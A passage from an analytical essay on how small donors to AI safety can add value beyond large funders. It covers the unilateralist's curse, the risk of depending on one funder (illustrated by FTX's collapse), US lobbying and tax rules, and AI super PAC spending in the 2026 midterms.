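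If AI safety funders judge applicants no better than medical funders do, the first example overstates their accuracy. If a funder accepted 50% of good groups and 20% of poor ones, 21% of the groups it rejected would be good. AI safety grantmakers may do better, because they often know the applicants and can see what earlier grants achieved.

Alexander reviewed his own grants in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* and was disappointed to find that people with obvious credentials had usually done better than small, informal startups. The prediction market site Manifold was an exception. The startup incubator Y Combinator had turned it down, but Alexander gave it $20,000 and it became one of his biggest successes. Its founders later created Manifund. He also found that when he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would produce results, his doubt had nearly always been right. A small donor needs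 no private information to apply this test.

### Projects that could do harm

Some projects, such as bad advocacy, can do damage as well as waste money. Alexander talked to grantmakers who had funded a lobbying group that looked excellent. They now feared it was doing more harm than good by taking attention from potentially better groups.

With projects like these, the number of independent donors becomes a problem in itself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want to do good and can each start a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone. If V is the true value, N is the number of people, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then:

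chance that someone goes ahead = 1 − F(−V)^N

The next table applies this to donors whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The harmful project has a true value of −1 and the good one +1.

| Donors who could each fund it alone | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that nobody funds the good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
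| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 82% | almost 0% |
| 20 | 97% | almost 0% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that each person become less willing to act alone. One way is to ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly, and to require a higher estimate of its value before acting. In one version of their model, each of two donors should give only if they estimate the project's value to be at least 0.54. With four donors, the minimum rises to 1.

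The last column shows the main objection to simply following a large funder. If every donor defers to Coefficient, the first row applies, and 16% of good projects like this one get no money from anyone because one funder misjudged them. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about a rule that lets the tallest person decide, which removes the bias toward acting but leaves everyone subject to that person's errors.

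A majority vote does better. With five donors, a majority would approve the harmful project about 3% of the time and reject the good one about as often. A donor usually can't hold a vote, but can ask a few well-informed people who reached their views separately.

The value of having an independent second funder depends on how bad the bad projects are. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organizations in which either of two people can approve a project with organizations in which both must agree. Those that need only one approval accept more good projects and more bad ones. If a second funder, as accurate as the one in the first example, looked at everything the first funder declined, it would add about 5 good groups and 6 poor ones. Its average dollar would do about 7 units of good, compared with 6 elsewhere. But if each dollar given to a poor group did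 2 units of harm instead of 1 unit of good, the average would fall to about 5, which is less than the dollar would do elsewhere.

Chen argued for accepting more bad grants because he thinks the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. In his example, one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing, so funding all of them does a net 600 units of good. If two projects did 1,000 units of good each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything would do a net 1,000 units of harm. In the same discussion, Jeff Kaufman pointed out that an investor in a failed startup loses only the investment, whereas a bad grant can do other people much more harm than the loss of the money.

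Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many advances came from people who defied the majority, which seems to support acting independently. They reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so conformist that a bias toward acting alone helped.

The unilateralist's curse is often weaker for a small donor than in the table, because $1,000 rarely starts a project by itself. If a harmful project needs money from three of ten donors rather than one, the chance that it gets enough falls from 82% to 20%. A donor should be most careful with a cheap project that could do lasting damage, especially when people who know the field have declined to fund it.

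### How to find out why a funder declined

A donor can most easily start by asking the organization which funders it approached, when, how much it requested and how far the application got. Linch said that the LTFF usually didn't give applicants detailed reasons, so it is normal for an organization to say it wasn't told why it was refused. An organization might leave out an embarrassing refusal, but that is risky because funders in such a small field often know each other.

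Funders are less likely to answer, particularly about a small gift. Chen thought even grantmakers should check with each other mainly on grants above about $50,000. A donor is more likely to get a reply to a question that can be answered in a minute without revealing anything private, such as "Did you assess this group, or is it outside what you fund?" Silence isn't evidence of a problem with the group, since a grantmaker may be too busy to reply or may never discuss applicants.

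Past grants can show whether a funder has stopped supporting a team. One biology team that applied to ACX Grants had impressed Alexander's scientific advisers. But a friend who invested in startups asked why the team was no longer getting money from an incubator that had backed it a few years earlier and was known for funding its teams well. The friend also noticed that an impressive executive no longer appeared in the team's reports. In AI safety, a donor can look for missing renewals in the public grant lists of Coefficient and SFF. A missing renewal may only mean that a three-year grant is still running, so the donor should ask before concluding that the funder has stopped its support.

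A donor should also check whether the funder excludes the group's whole category of work, and whether it did when the group applied, because exclusions can change. Good Ventures, for example, reopened some areas in 2025. Sometimes the obstacle is only the applicant's request for privacy. In *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, EA Funds told applicants who wanted to stay out of its public reports that it might be uncomfortable paying them privately, and might then ask to forward their applications to private donors or other large funders.

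Finally, the group may never have applied. Linch's warning was about projects that a donor hears of through the usual channels, and grantmakers have probably heard of those too. A project that the donor learned about from a friend is less likely to have been screened by anyone.

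## Does having many funders make an organization more independent?

Organizations that already have a large funder often ask other people for money so that they depend on it less. This could help in four ways. The organization might survive if a funder left, its staff might feel freer to publish unwelcome findings, outsiders might trust it more, and good work might get money even if one funder overlooked it. Each benefit needs something different from the funders:

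| Benefit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Survival | The funders' money comes from sources that are unlikely to fail together |
| Freedom to publish | The organization can afford to lose any one funder |
| Credibility | The people it wants to persuade don't distrust its funders |
| Protection against blind spots | People with different views decide what to fund |

### When a funder disappears

Suppose every funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. An organization with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its income. With two equal funders who decide independently, it has a 1% chance of losing everything and an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is the same, but many organizations could get through a year on half their income. If the same event would drive both funders away, the second one adds no protection.

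The collapse of the FTX Future Fund shows how this can go wrong. The fund started in February 2022, mostly with money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). Of these, 76 were for AI, worth $20 million. The fund also paid more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety.

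FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that it probably wouldn't honor its commitments. For *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) interviewed a Cambridge PhD student in the philosophy of computer science who was still waiting for a $158,000 grant. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding, but he couldn't find any and left the next day.

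Grantees might have had to return money they had already received, because FTX's new managers wanted to repay its customers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a technical research group, had received $1.25 million and hadn't spent most of it. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and later returned it, minus legal and administrative costs.

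Lightcone had already spent or committed its FTX money. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. Oliver Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay FTX. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities. Lightcone got into serious trouble despite having two other large funders, whereas ARC had unspent cash as well as willing supporters.

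Adding FTX as a funder also created a liability that groups funded entirely by Open Philanthropy did not have. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX money in a settlement. FTX's managers also looked into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, according to Nover in *Hard Numbers*.

Even so, such a group could lose money because of the collapse. Open Philanthropy invited FTX grantees who worked in its areas to apply for help, but didn't promise to replace their grants. It also paused most new funding for AI safety, biosecurity and the effective altruism community while it worked out how far to raise its bar for grants. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, estimated that about 55% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in these areas over the previous 18 months would have met the new bar.

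Karnofsky gave several reasons for the change. FTX's failure had left more groups looking for money, the field had grown, and a fall in Meta's share price had reduced Open Philanthropy's assets. So one large funder disappeared when the other had less money. Karnofsky still expected Open Philanthropy's total giving in these areas to stay level or rise, but many more groups were competing for it.

Other donors have sometimes kept work alive, as the Navigation Fund did with Rethink Priorities' insect research. But the organization's other projects on wild animals and invertebrates had no secure replacement, as a staff member wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

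Lightcone found a broader group of donors only after its usual funders had pulled back. In late 2024, Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's costs, and expected to spend about $3 million over the next year. It survived, but it could reach many potential donors through the website it runs. A research group little known outside the field would find it much harder to attract new donors.

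### Freedom to publish unwelcome findings

In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, Carl Shulman argued that a dominant funder can affect an organization's work without giving orders. Analysts may feel less free to publish results the funder won't like, and scientists may put too much effort into impressing the grantmaker. Shulman thought that with several funders, some of their biases could cancel out.

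How much independence an organization gains from having many funders depends heavily on the largest funder's share of its income. Suppose publishing a report carries a 10% risk that the main funder will leave. If that funder provides 80% of the organization's income, the expected loss is 8% of income. At 70% it is 7%, and at 20% it is 2%. A director who would suppress the report when the funder provides 80% of income would probably also suppress it at 70%.

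No study seems to have compared what AI safety organizations publish when they have one dominant funder and when they have many. People who know the funders disagree about how they treat critics. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI poses such a risk. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did seem willing to work with its critics, but he thought Good Ventures was much less willing. He believed a group could lose its grant for publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz.

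Habryka also argued in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. The hosts warned that the episode was fairly one-sided. In 2026, Moskovitz agreed to put money into Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had launched, so years of public criticism hadn't made cooperation impossible. But Habryka already had other donors and a large audience, so his case is weak evidence about a junior researcher at a group that gets nearly all its money from Good Ventures. Nobody can count the criticisms such people chose not to publish.

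### Why a funder may want to stay below half

Large funders have their own reasons not to provide most of a group's budget. Shulman pointed out that it is hard for them to stop funding a group that depends on them. If the group collapses, its staff lose their jobs and the funder may get bad press. Other organizations may then be less willing to rely on that funder.

Open Philanthropy often tried to avoid this position, though it doesn't seem to have published a fixed 50% limit. GiveWell also tried to limit how much of its operating budget came from Good Ventures. Some grantees want such a limit too, and Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal 1:1 matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

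The kind of limit that creates an implicit match can also leave a group with much less money. Under a 50% limit, a group that could use $2 million but has raised only $400,000 from other donors would have a budget of only $800,000. Many groups evidently prefer the extra money to such a limit. Benjamin Todd wrote of organizations that got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures.

### Credibility in policy

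In policy work, a group's effectiveness can depend on who funds it. Coefficient Giving says, for example, that right-of-center groups benefit from visibly right-of-center funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from visibly European ones. A legislator may ignore even a good proposal to change European law after hearing that an American foundation paid for it. For this reason, Coefficient usually advises other donors in this area on their own giving rather than pooling their money in a central fund.

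Critics have used Open Philanthropy's grants to question its grantees' motives. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* noted that The Argument, a center-left outlet, had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and then published articles critical of AI companies. The grant was for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. This timing doesn't show that the grant influenced the articles, since the outlet's writers may have already held those views. The Examiner also criticized fellowship programs that train people for policy jobs.

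Some people who want stricter limits on AI have made almost the opposite complaint. They say that people connected to Open Philanthropy have preferred to work with AI companies rather than oppose them, and that some advocates have held back for fear of hurting Anthropic.

Responding to criticism from several directions in 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that almost all the US policy work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, and that its own AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies. He also considered the leading AI companies' safety precautions inadequate and said that several grantees regularly criticized them. These are reasonable answers to the charge that Open Philanthropy dictates what its grantees say, but a funder can still have a lot of influence because it helps decide who can afford to work on AI policy full time.

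Adding small donors does little to prevent this kind of attack, because a hostile journalist can mention a $1 million grant whether it makes up 80% of a group's income or 10%. Muehlhauser noted that some organizations can achieve more if they get most or all of their money from donors other than Good Ventures. Replacing the last of their Good Ventures money may help these organizations' reputations more than reducing its share from 80% to 70%.

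Money isn't always what such groups lack, either. Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-center work on catastrophic AI risks, but that his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend. Habryka doubted this, and thought Open Philanthropy wasn't in touch with most of the people who could do the work. If Muehlhauser was right, a conservative donor could help more by finding a founder than by giving more money.

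### Work that one funder overlooks

In the clearest example of a blind spot, Open Philanthropy admitted that it was slow to expand its technical safety funding, even though it already believed that advances in AI were making this research more valuable. The technical safety team later tripled in size, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. One of Coefficient's grantmakers thought that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. This suggests that a lot of good work could have used more money in 2024, although some of the projects funded in 2025 may not have existed a year earlier. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting technical work independently, but Manifund puts its total giving for 2025 at only about $15 million. Independent funders can therefore notice work that a larger funder has missed but be far too small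 to fund all of it.

A single funder can also reduce its blind spots by letting more people make decisions. The Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors, and most of their grants went to opportunities that its own staff wouldn't have known about, according to Beckstead and colleagues. But having many regrantors didn't protect grantees when FTX failed, because all the money came from the same source.

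Several donors with separate fortunes may still follow the same adviser, read the same forums and overlook the same projects. An organization that depends on them is safer if one goes bankrupt, but a donor looking for neglected work would learn little from their combined judgment. But Muehlhauser said that the donors his team advised, apart from Good Ventures, turned down most of its recommendations, which suggests that they use their own judgment.

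### What a few hundred small gifts change

Suppose an organization has an income of $2 million, of which $1.6 million (80%) comes from one funder. The number of $1,000 gifts it needs to reduce that share depends on how the funder responds:

| What the main funder does for each $1 given | Gifts needed to reach 70% | Gifts needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts its grant by $1 | 200 | 600 |
| Changes nothing | 286 | 1,200 |
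| Adds $1 to its grant | 500 | No number is enough |

Funging makes the main funder's share fall fastest, but it doesn't increase the organization's budget. If the funder instead matches every gift, its share falls to 70% when the budget reaches $3 million, 50% more than before. The share alone is therefore a poor measure of what donors have achieved.

A single $1,000 gift reduces the main funder's share of the organization's income from 80% to 79.96% if that funder keeps giving the same amount. Even with 286 such gifts, the organization would have about $686,000 a year if its main funder left, just over a third of its original income, and would have to let most of its staff go. If it had saved the $286,000 instead of spending it, the money would pay for about seven weeks at its original size, which might be enough time to finish an application to another funder.

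The number of donors matters even when the total they give is the same. Suppose each donor has a 20% chance of stopping next year. If one person gives the whole $286,000, there is a 20% chance of losing all of it. If 286 people give $1,000 each and decide independently, about 57 will stop, and the organization will almost certainly keep at least 70% of the money. The average loss is the same, but the second case is much easier to plan for. Having many small donors also means that no single one can threaten the budget over a report they dislike.

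For an advocacy group, a long list of local donors can also show that it isn't just a front for one rich person, which is what critics mean when they call a campaign "astroturf". For a laboratory that publishes technical papers, this is probably worth very little. (US tax law gives some organizations another reason to want many donors.)

These advantages shrink if the donors are likely to stop giving at the same time. A scandal in the effective altruism community or a bad year for technology shares could lead hundreds of them to stop at once.

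### The costs of a broad donor base

Thanking donors, sending them receipts and answering their questions takes staff time. If this takes half an hour per donor each year, 286 donors take 143 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. That may be acceptable for $286,000, but finding the donors takes much longer. Even MIRI, which is well known and had a large match, attracted only about 350 donors in 2025. A three-person group that tried to find nearly as many might have little time left for research.

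Donations from people who work at AI companies can also make a group look more independent than it is. Suppose a group that tests AI models gets $50,000 from each of ten employees of the same company. The group has ten donors, but all of them may own shares that would fall in value if it published a damaging report about the company's latest model. Its staff could worry about this even if no donor complained. Some critics also fear that donations from Anthropic's staff will favor technical research over campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI.

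Large funders can have this conflict too, since Tallinn and Moskovitz may have a lot invested in AI. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some organizations may prefer funders without Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies. A group that tests or campaigns against those companies therefore has good reason to value $1,000 from a teacher or doctor more than $1,000 from an AI engineer, especially if it publishes where its money comes from.

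## What can individuals fund that foundations legally cannot?

US law bars private foundations from paying for election campaigns and penalizes them for paying for lobbying, while individuals may pay for both. A foundation such as Good Ventures therefore can't simply fund this work if small donors don't. But the people behind large foundations can legally spend their own money on most of the same things.

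### The US rules

A 501(c)(3) charity can take tax-deductible gifts, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not take sides in an election. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group can lobby without limit and can support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports.

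The tax rules in the table come mainly from the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), an overview by congressional staff. The limit on contributions to candidates comes from *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington.

| Who gives | To a charity that lobbies | To a 501(c)(4) group | To a super PAC | To a candidate |
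|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes, but not earmarked for lobbying | Only for charitable work other than lobbying, with extra oversight | No | No |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes, but money earmarked for lobbying counts toward its own lobbying limit | Only for charitable work, and lobbying money counts toward its own limit | No | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes, but sponsors often refuse to earmark money for lobbying | Only for charitable work, with extra oversight, and many sponsors refuse | No | No |
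| Individual | Yes, without limit | Yes, without limit | Yes, without limit | Up to $3,500 per election |

Primary and general elections have separate contribution limits, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 in the 2026 cycle. The Federal Election Commission adjusts these limits every two years. Foreign citizens may not give to super PACs or candidates unless they are permanent US residents, which rules out many AI safety donors.

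The "extra oversight" requires a foundation to look into an advocacy group before making a grant, sign an agreement with specific terms, get a report afterwards and tell the tax authorities about the grant. Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017) notes that many foundations hesitate to do this paperwork, especially those without professional staff.

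Large funders can still support advocacy groups in other ways, since a wealthy couple can give personally or set up their own advocacy fund. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million in general support for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) group.

### How much a charity may lobby

A foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give general support to a charity that lobbies. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that a small part of its work is trying to influence state mental health laws. The foundation owes no penalty for a general support grant, even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying. A foundation's unrestricted grant to such a charity can therefore fund anything that a small donor's unrestricted gift could.

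The rules are tighter when a foundation funds a specific project. If a project costs $500,000 and $100,000 of that is for lobbying, a foundation can safely give up to $400,000. The other $100,000 has to come from individuals or the charity's general funds.

Charities can choose to have their lobbying measured against a fixed schedule, known as the 501(h) test after a section of the tax code. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the amounts. A charity that spends $3 million a year may spend $300,000 of it on lobbying:

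| Part of the budget | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1.5 million | 5% | $75,000 |
| **Total** | | **$300,000** |

Only a quarter of the lobbying allowance, or $75,000, may go toward urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and can lose its tax exemption if it goes far over the limit for several years. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches at a budget of $17 million. A charity that spends $40 million can therefore use only 2.5% of its budget for lobbying.

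Much policy work doesn't count against this allowance. The Joint Committee on Taxation explains that a charity may publish nonpartisan analysis of a bill without this counting as lobbying, as long as the analysis doesn't call for action on the bill. Talking to a federal agency about a regulation generally doesn't count either.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) group, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. A charity with a $3 million budget could legally have spent nearly as much. At this scale, a charity's own caution or its funders' preferences often limit lobbying more than the law does.

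### Keeping public charity status

Small gifts can also help an organization remain a public charity. Most charities that rely on donations have to show that at least a third of their support over five years came from the public. Gifts from any one private donor, including a foundation, count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. An organization that fails the test can become a private foundation. Its lobbying would then be subject to penalty taxes, and other foundations would find it harder to fund.

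Suppose a charity received $8 million from one private foundation and $2 million from small donors over five years. Only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support, so the charity has $2.2 million in public support, or 22% of its total. It would need about $1.65 million more in small gifts to get back to one-third, because each gift also raises the total.

At the one-third threshold, the foundation can provide at most about 69% of the charity's income. Each extra dollar from small donors then lets the foundation give about $2.19 more. This is another implicit match, set by tax law rather than by the organization or its funder.

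A charity with at least 10% public support can still qualify as a public charity if it actively seeks broad support and meets some other conditions, and it doesn't normally lose that status by falling short in a single year. The charity with 22% public support might therefore keep its status without any new donors.

Money from a donor-advised fund has counted in full, because the legal donor is the public charity that runs the fund. If the family behind the foundation had sent $1.13 million of the $8 million through such a fund, the charity would have reached one-third without any new gifts. The IRS said in 2017 that it was considering counting this money as the original donor's, so a charity should check the current rule.

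### What each kind of gift costs after tax

Donors can't deduct gifts to advocacy groups, super PACs or candidates, so a gift to a charity may cost them less. The difference depends on their income and how they file. Under rules that began in 2026, people who itemize save nothing on gifts up to the first 0.5% of their income, and at most 35 cents per dollar after that. People who take the standard deduction can deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple.

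For someone who itemizes, with income A and tax rate t, a gift of X that exceeds the 0.5% floor costs:

cost after federal tax = X − t × (X − 0.005 × A)

The last column of the table shows how much more good per dollar an advocacy group would have to do to make up for the lost deduction.

| Donor | Gift to a charity | Tax saved | Cost to the donor | Extra good needed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
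| $100,000 income, standard deduction, 22% rate | $5,000 | $220 | $4,780 | 5% |
| $200,000 income, itemizes, 24% rate | $10,000 | $2,160 | $7,840 | 28% |
| $3 million income, itemizes, 35% rate | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 0% |
| $5 million income, itemizes, 35% rate | $1 million | $341,250 | $658,750 | 52% |

Most Americans take the standard deduction, so tax is a weak reason for a typical small donor to prefer a charity. State taxes can change the figures. So can shares that have risen in value, because a donor who gives the shares themselves to a charity or a 501(c)(4) group avoids the capital gains tax on selling them. That doesn't work for gifts to candidates, according to a correction to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. (Transformer is a publication about AI policy whose main donor is Coefficient Giving.)

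In the UK, a charity may campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purpose, but it can't exist only for politics or support a party or candidate. The UK has no percentage limit like the American one, and a charitable foundation can fund such campaigning on the same terms. Under Gift Aid, a tax relief, a taxpayer's £1,000 gift brings a charity £1,250, and someone who pays 40% tax can also claim £250 back. Gifts to parties, candidates and non-charitable campaign groups don't qualify. UK election law has mainly limited what parties and candidates may spend, not how much an eligible person may give them.

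### Should donors move from research charities to advocacy groups?

Some people in the field argue that small donors should redirect their donations from research charities to 501(c)(4) groups, after adjusting for tax. Foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching programs give little money to these groups. Coefficient can support some of them but may worry about its reputation. Supporters also point out that eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than 300 times as much as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent.

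That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since large technology companies also lobby about taxes, competition law and other issues. It is also weak evidence of what another $1,000 would achieve. If the companies can easily outspend any new lobbyist, the money might do more good in a less contested area.

Others reply that advocacy is short of money compared with research, whatever an organization's tax status. MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI US all do advocacy as 501(c)(3) charities. One donor who had looked into such groups thought that all of them except perhaps MIRI were short of money, because most large funders dislike this kind of work. If that is right, a donor who cares about advocacy should compare charities and 501(c)(4) groups on their merits. Lobbying is hard for outsiders to judge because so much of it happens in private meetings. A group may also be short of money partly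 because of its own failings, as the Center for AI Policy was.

Not all advocacy groups are short of money. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had provided $20 million of that and gave another $20 million in July, bringing the total to at least $100 million. A $1,000 gift would increase that total by at most 0.001%.

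Anthropic (2026) stated that Public First Action can't use any of the company's $40 million to influence the election of a candidate. The money can still affect elections indirectly, because if it covers the group's public education work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Someone who gives to the group to support education may therefore be adding to its election budget.

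Smaller groups may be a better choice for small donors, but some don't want small gifts. ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on the risk of human extinction, accepted only donations of $100,000 or more when supporters of the argument recommended it. The Secure AI Project said in 2025 that it especially wanted more individual donors, at any amount, to show that it had broad support.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

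AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Two networks provided most of the money, and each has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. Public First, the network connected to Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that Meta was spending $65 million on super PACs for state elections and that Innovation Council Action planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans.

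Most of the two networks' money went to primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million there, and found in late October that only 5% of direct spending had gone to contested general election races. These are some of the best-documented contests:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15M for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1M against him | Bores lost |
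| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center super PAC: $4.8M for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
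| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

These results don't show what effect the money had. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever network had backed them. A national swing toward Democrats could explain those losses even if AI spending had no effect.

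A super PAC's overall win record is an even poorer guide, because the PAC can improve it by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

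Some of the spending probably helped the other side. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores encouraged other wealthy people to back him, while Public First's support let his opponents say he was beholden to billionaires. When a donation prompts an equal donation to the other side, the net effect can be close to zero.

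The New York race also shows why a donor has to compare a candidate with the likely alternative. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so a Bores victory might have changed less in Congress than the amount of money in the race suggests.

Public First's spending might still have mattered outside New York, even though Bores lost. White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If legislators elsewhere expect $8 million in attack ads for sponsoring an AI bill, fewer may do it. Public First's spending could have reduced that fear, but nobody seems to have measured this.

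### Donors who stay anonymous

Super PACs have to name their donors, but 501(c)(4) groups generally don't. A 501(c)(4) that gives money to a super PAC can therefore keep its own donors anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had sent super PACs at least $5.5 million from people it didn't identify. That money couldn't have come from Anthropic because of the restriction on its gift.

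According to the article, this is awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future disclosed its super PACs' donors, but it also funds a 501(c)(4) group that has its own undisclosed donors. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. The arrangement is legal, and one person who had openly given $500,000 to Public First Action's super PAC thought it was fairly standard.

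A small donor may have good reasons to want privacy, such as a job that requires political neutrality. But a donor who values a group for its independence should ask who else funds it. If the group won't say, the donor has to take its independence largely on trust.

### Gifts that no billionaire can replace

Candidates' campaigns are the only recipients in the first table to which a billionaire can give no more than a well-paid engineer can. Each person can give a candidate at most $7,000 over the primary and general election, so it takes at least 143 people to give a candidate $1 million. A large donor is therefore not allowed to cover a campaign's shortfall personally.

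Employees of AI companies have used this route more than most people. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. Bores alone received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, which implies at least 27 donors, since each could give at most $7,000.

Campaigns can also do more with this money than a super PAC can do for them. They can hire staff, organize events and choose their own message, whereas a super PAC can't coordinate with the candidate. They qualify for cheaper television advertising close to an election. One adviser to political donors estimates that the best gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups, but gave no supporting calculation.

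A reader of Transformer objected that $880,000 is tiny next to the $25 million that super PACs had by then spent on AI-related races, so direct gifts would have to be many times as effective per dollar to have as much influence. That is fair about the totals, but a donor with $3,500 needs only to compare what another $3,500 would do as a direct gift and as a super PAC donation.

A $3,500 gift to a candidate probably wouldn't do much in most races. Suppose another $1 million would raise a candidate's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The gift would then raise it by 0.007 points, or about 1 in 14,000. Whether that is worth $3,500 depends on how differently the two candidates would act on AI and how much one member of Congress can change. The gift is worth most in a close primary with little money, between candidates who clearly disagree about AI, and least in a safe seat.

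Some funging is still possible under the cap. A wealthy person may give less to a super PAC supporting a candidate if the candidate's campaign looks well funded. If the super PAC spends 50 cents less for each dollar given to the campaign, and a super PAC dollar is half as useful to the candidate as a campaign dollar, the gift keeps three-quarters of its effect on the race.

Such a gift is also likely to become public. The FEC publishes the names and employers of people who give a campaign more than $200 in total, and anyone can search these records years later.

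## When does a small donor know more than a large funder?

Large funders also pass over small projects they could legally fund, because a small grant takes their staff nearly as long as a large one. A small donor who already knows the applicant can sometimes fund these projects instead. But several programs now specialize in small grants, so the donor has to know something that the staff of those programs don't.

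### The fixed cost of a grant

Before a foundation makes a grant, its staff have to read the proposal, talk to the applicant, check references, get approval, and handle the contract and tax rules. Much of this takes as long for $5,000 as for $500,000. One fund whose managers worked in their spare time put its staff costs at about $750 a grant and the managers' time at another $2,000 to $4,000. Together these come to 55% to 95% of a $5,000 grant, but less than 1% of a $500,000 one.

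Applying for a grant also takes applicants time. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* allowed some teams to pay an applicant up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours of work if they had asked a lot of the applicant and then declined to make the grant.

At about $15,000 an hour, a grantmaker who moves $30 million a year gets through $120,000 a day. The table shows how long this person can spend on a request without falling behind that pace:

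| Request | Time available |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20 minutes |
| $50,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
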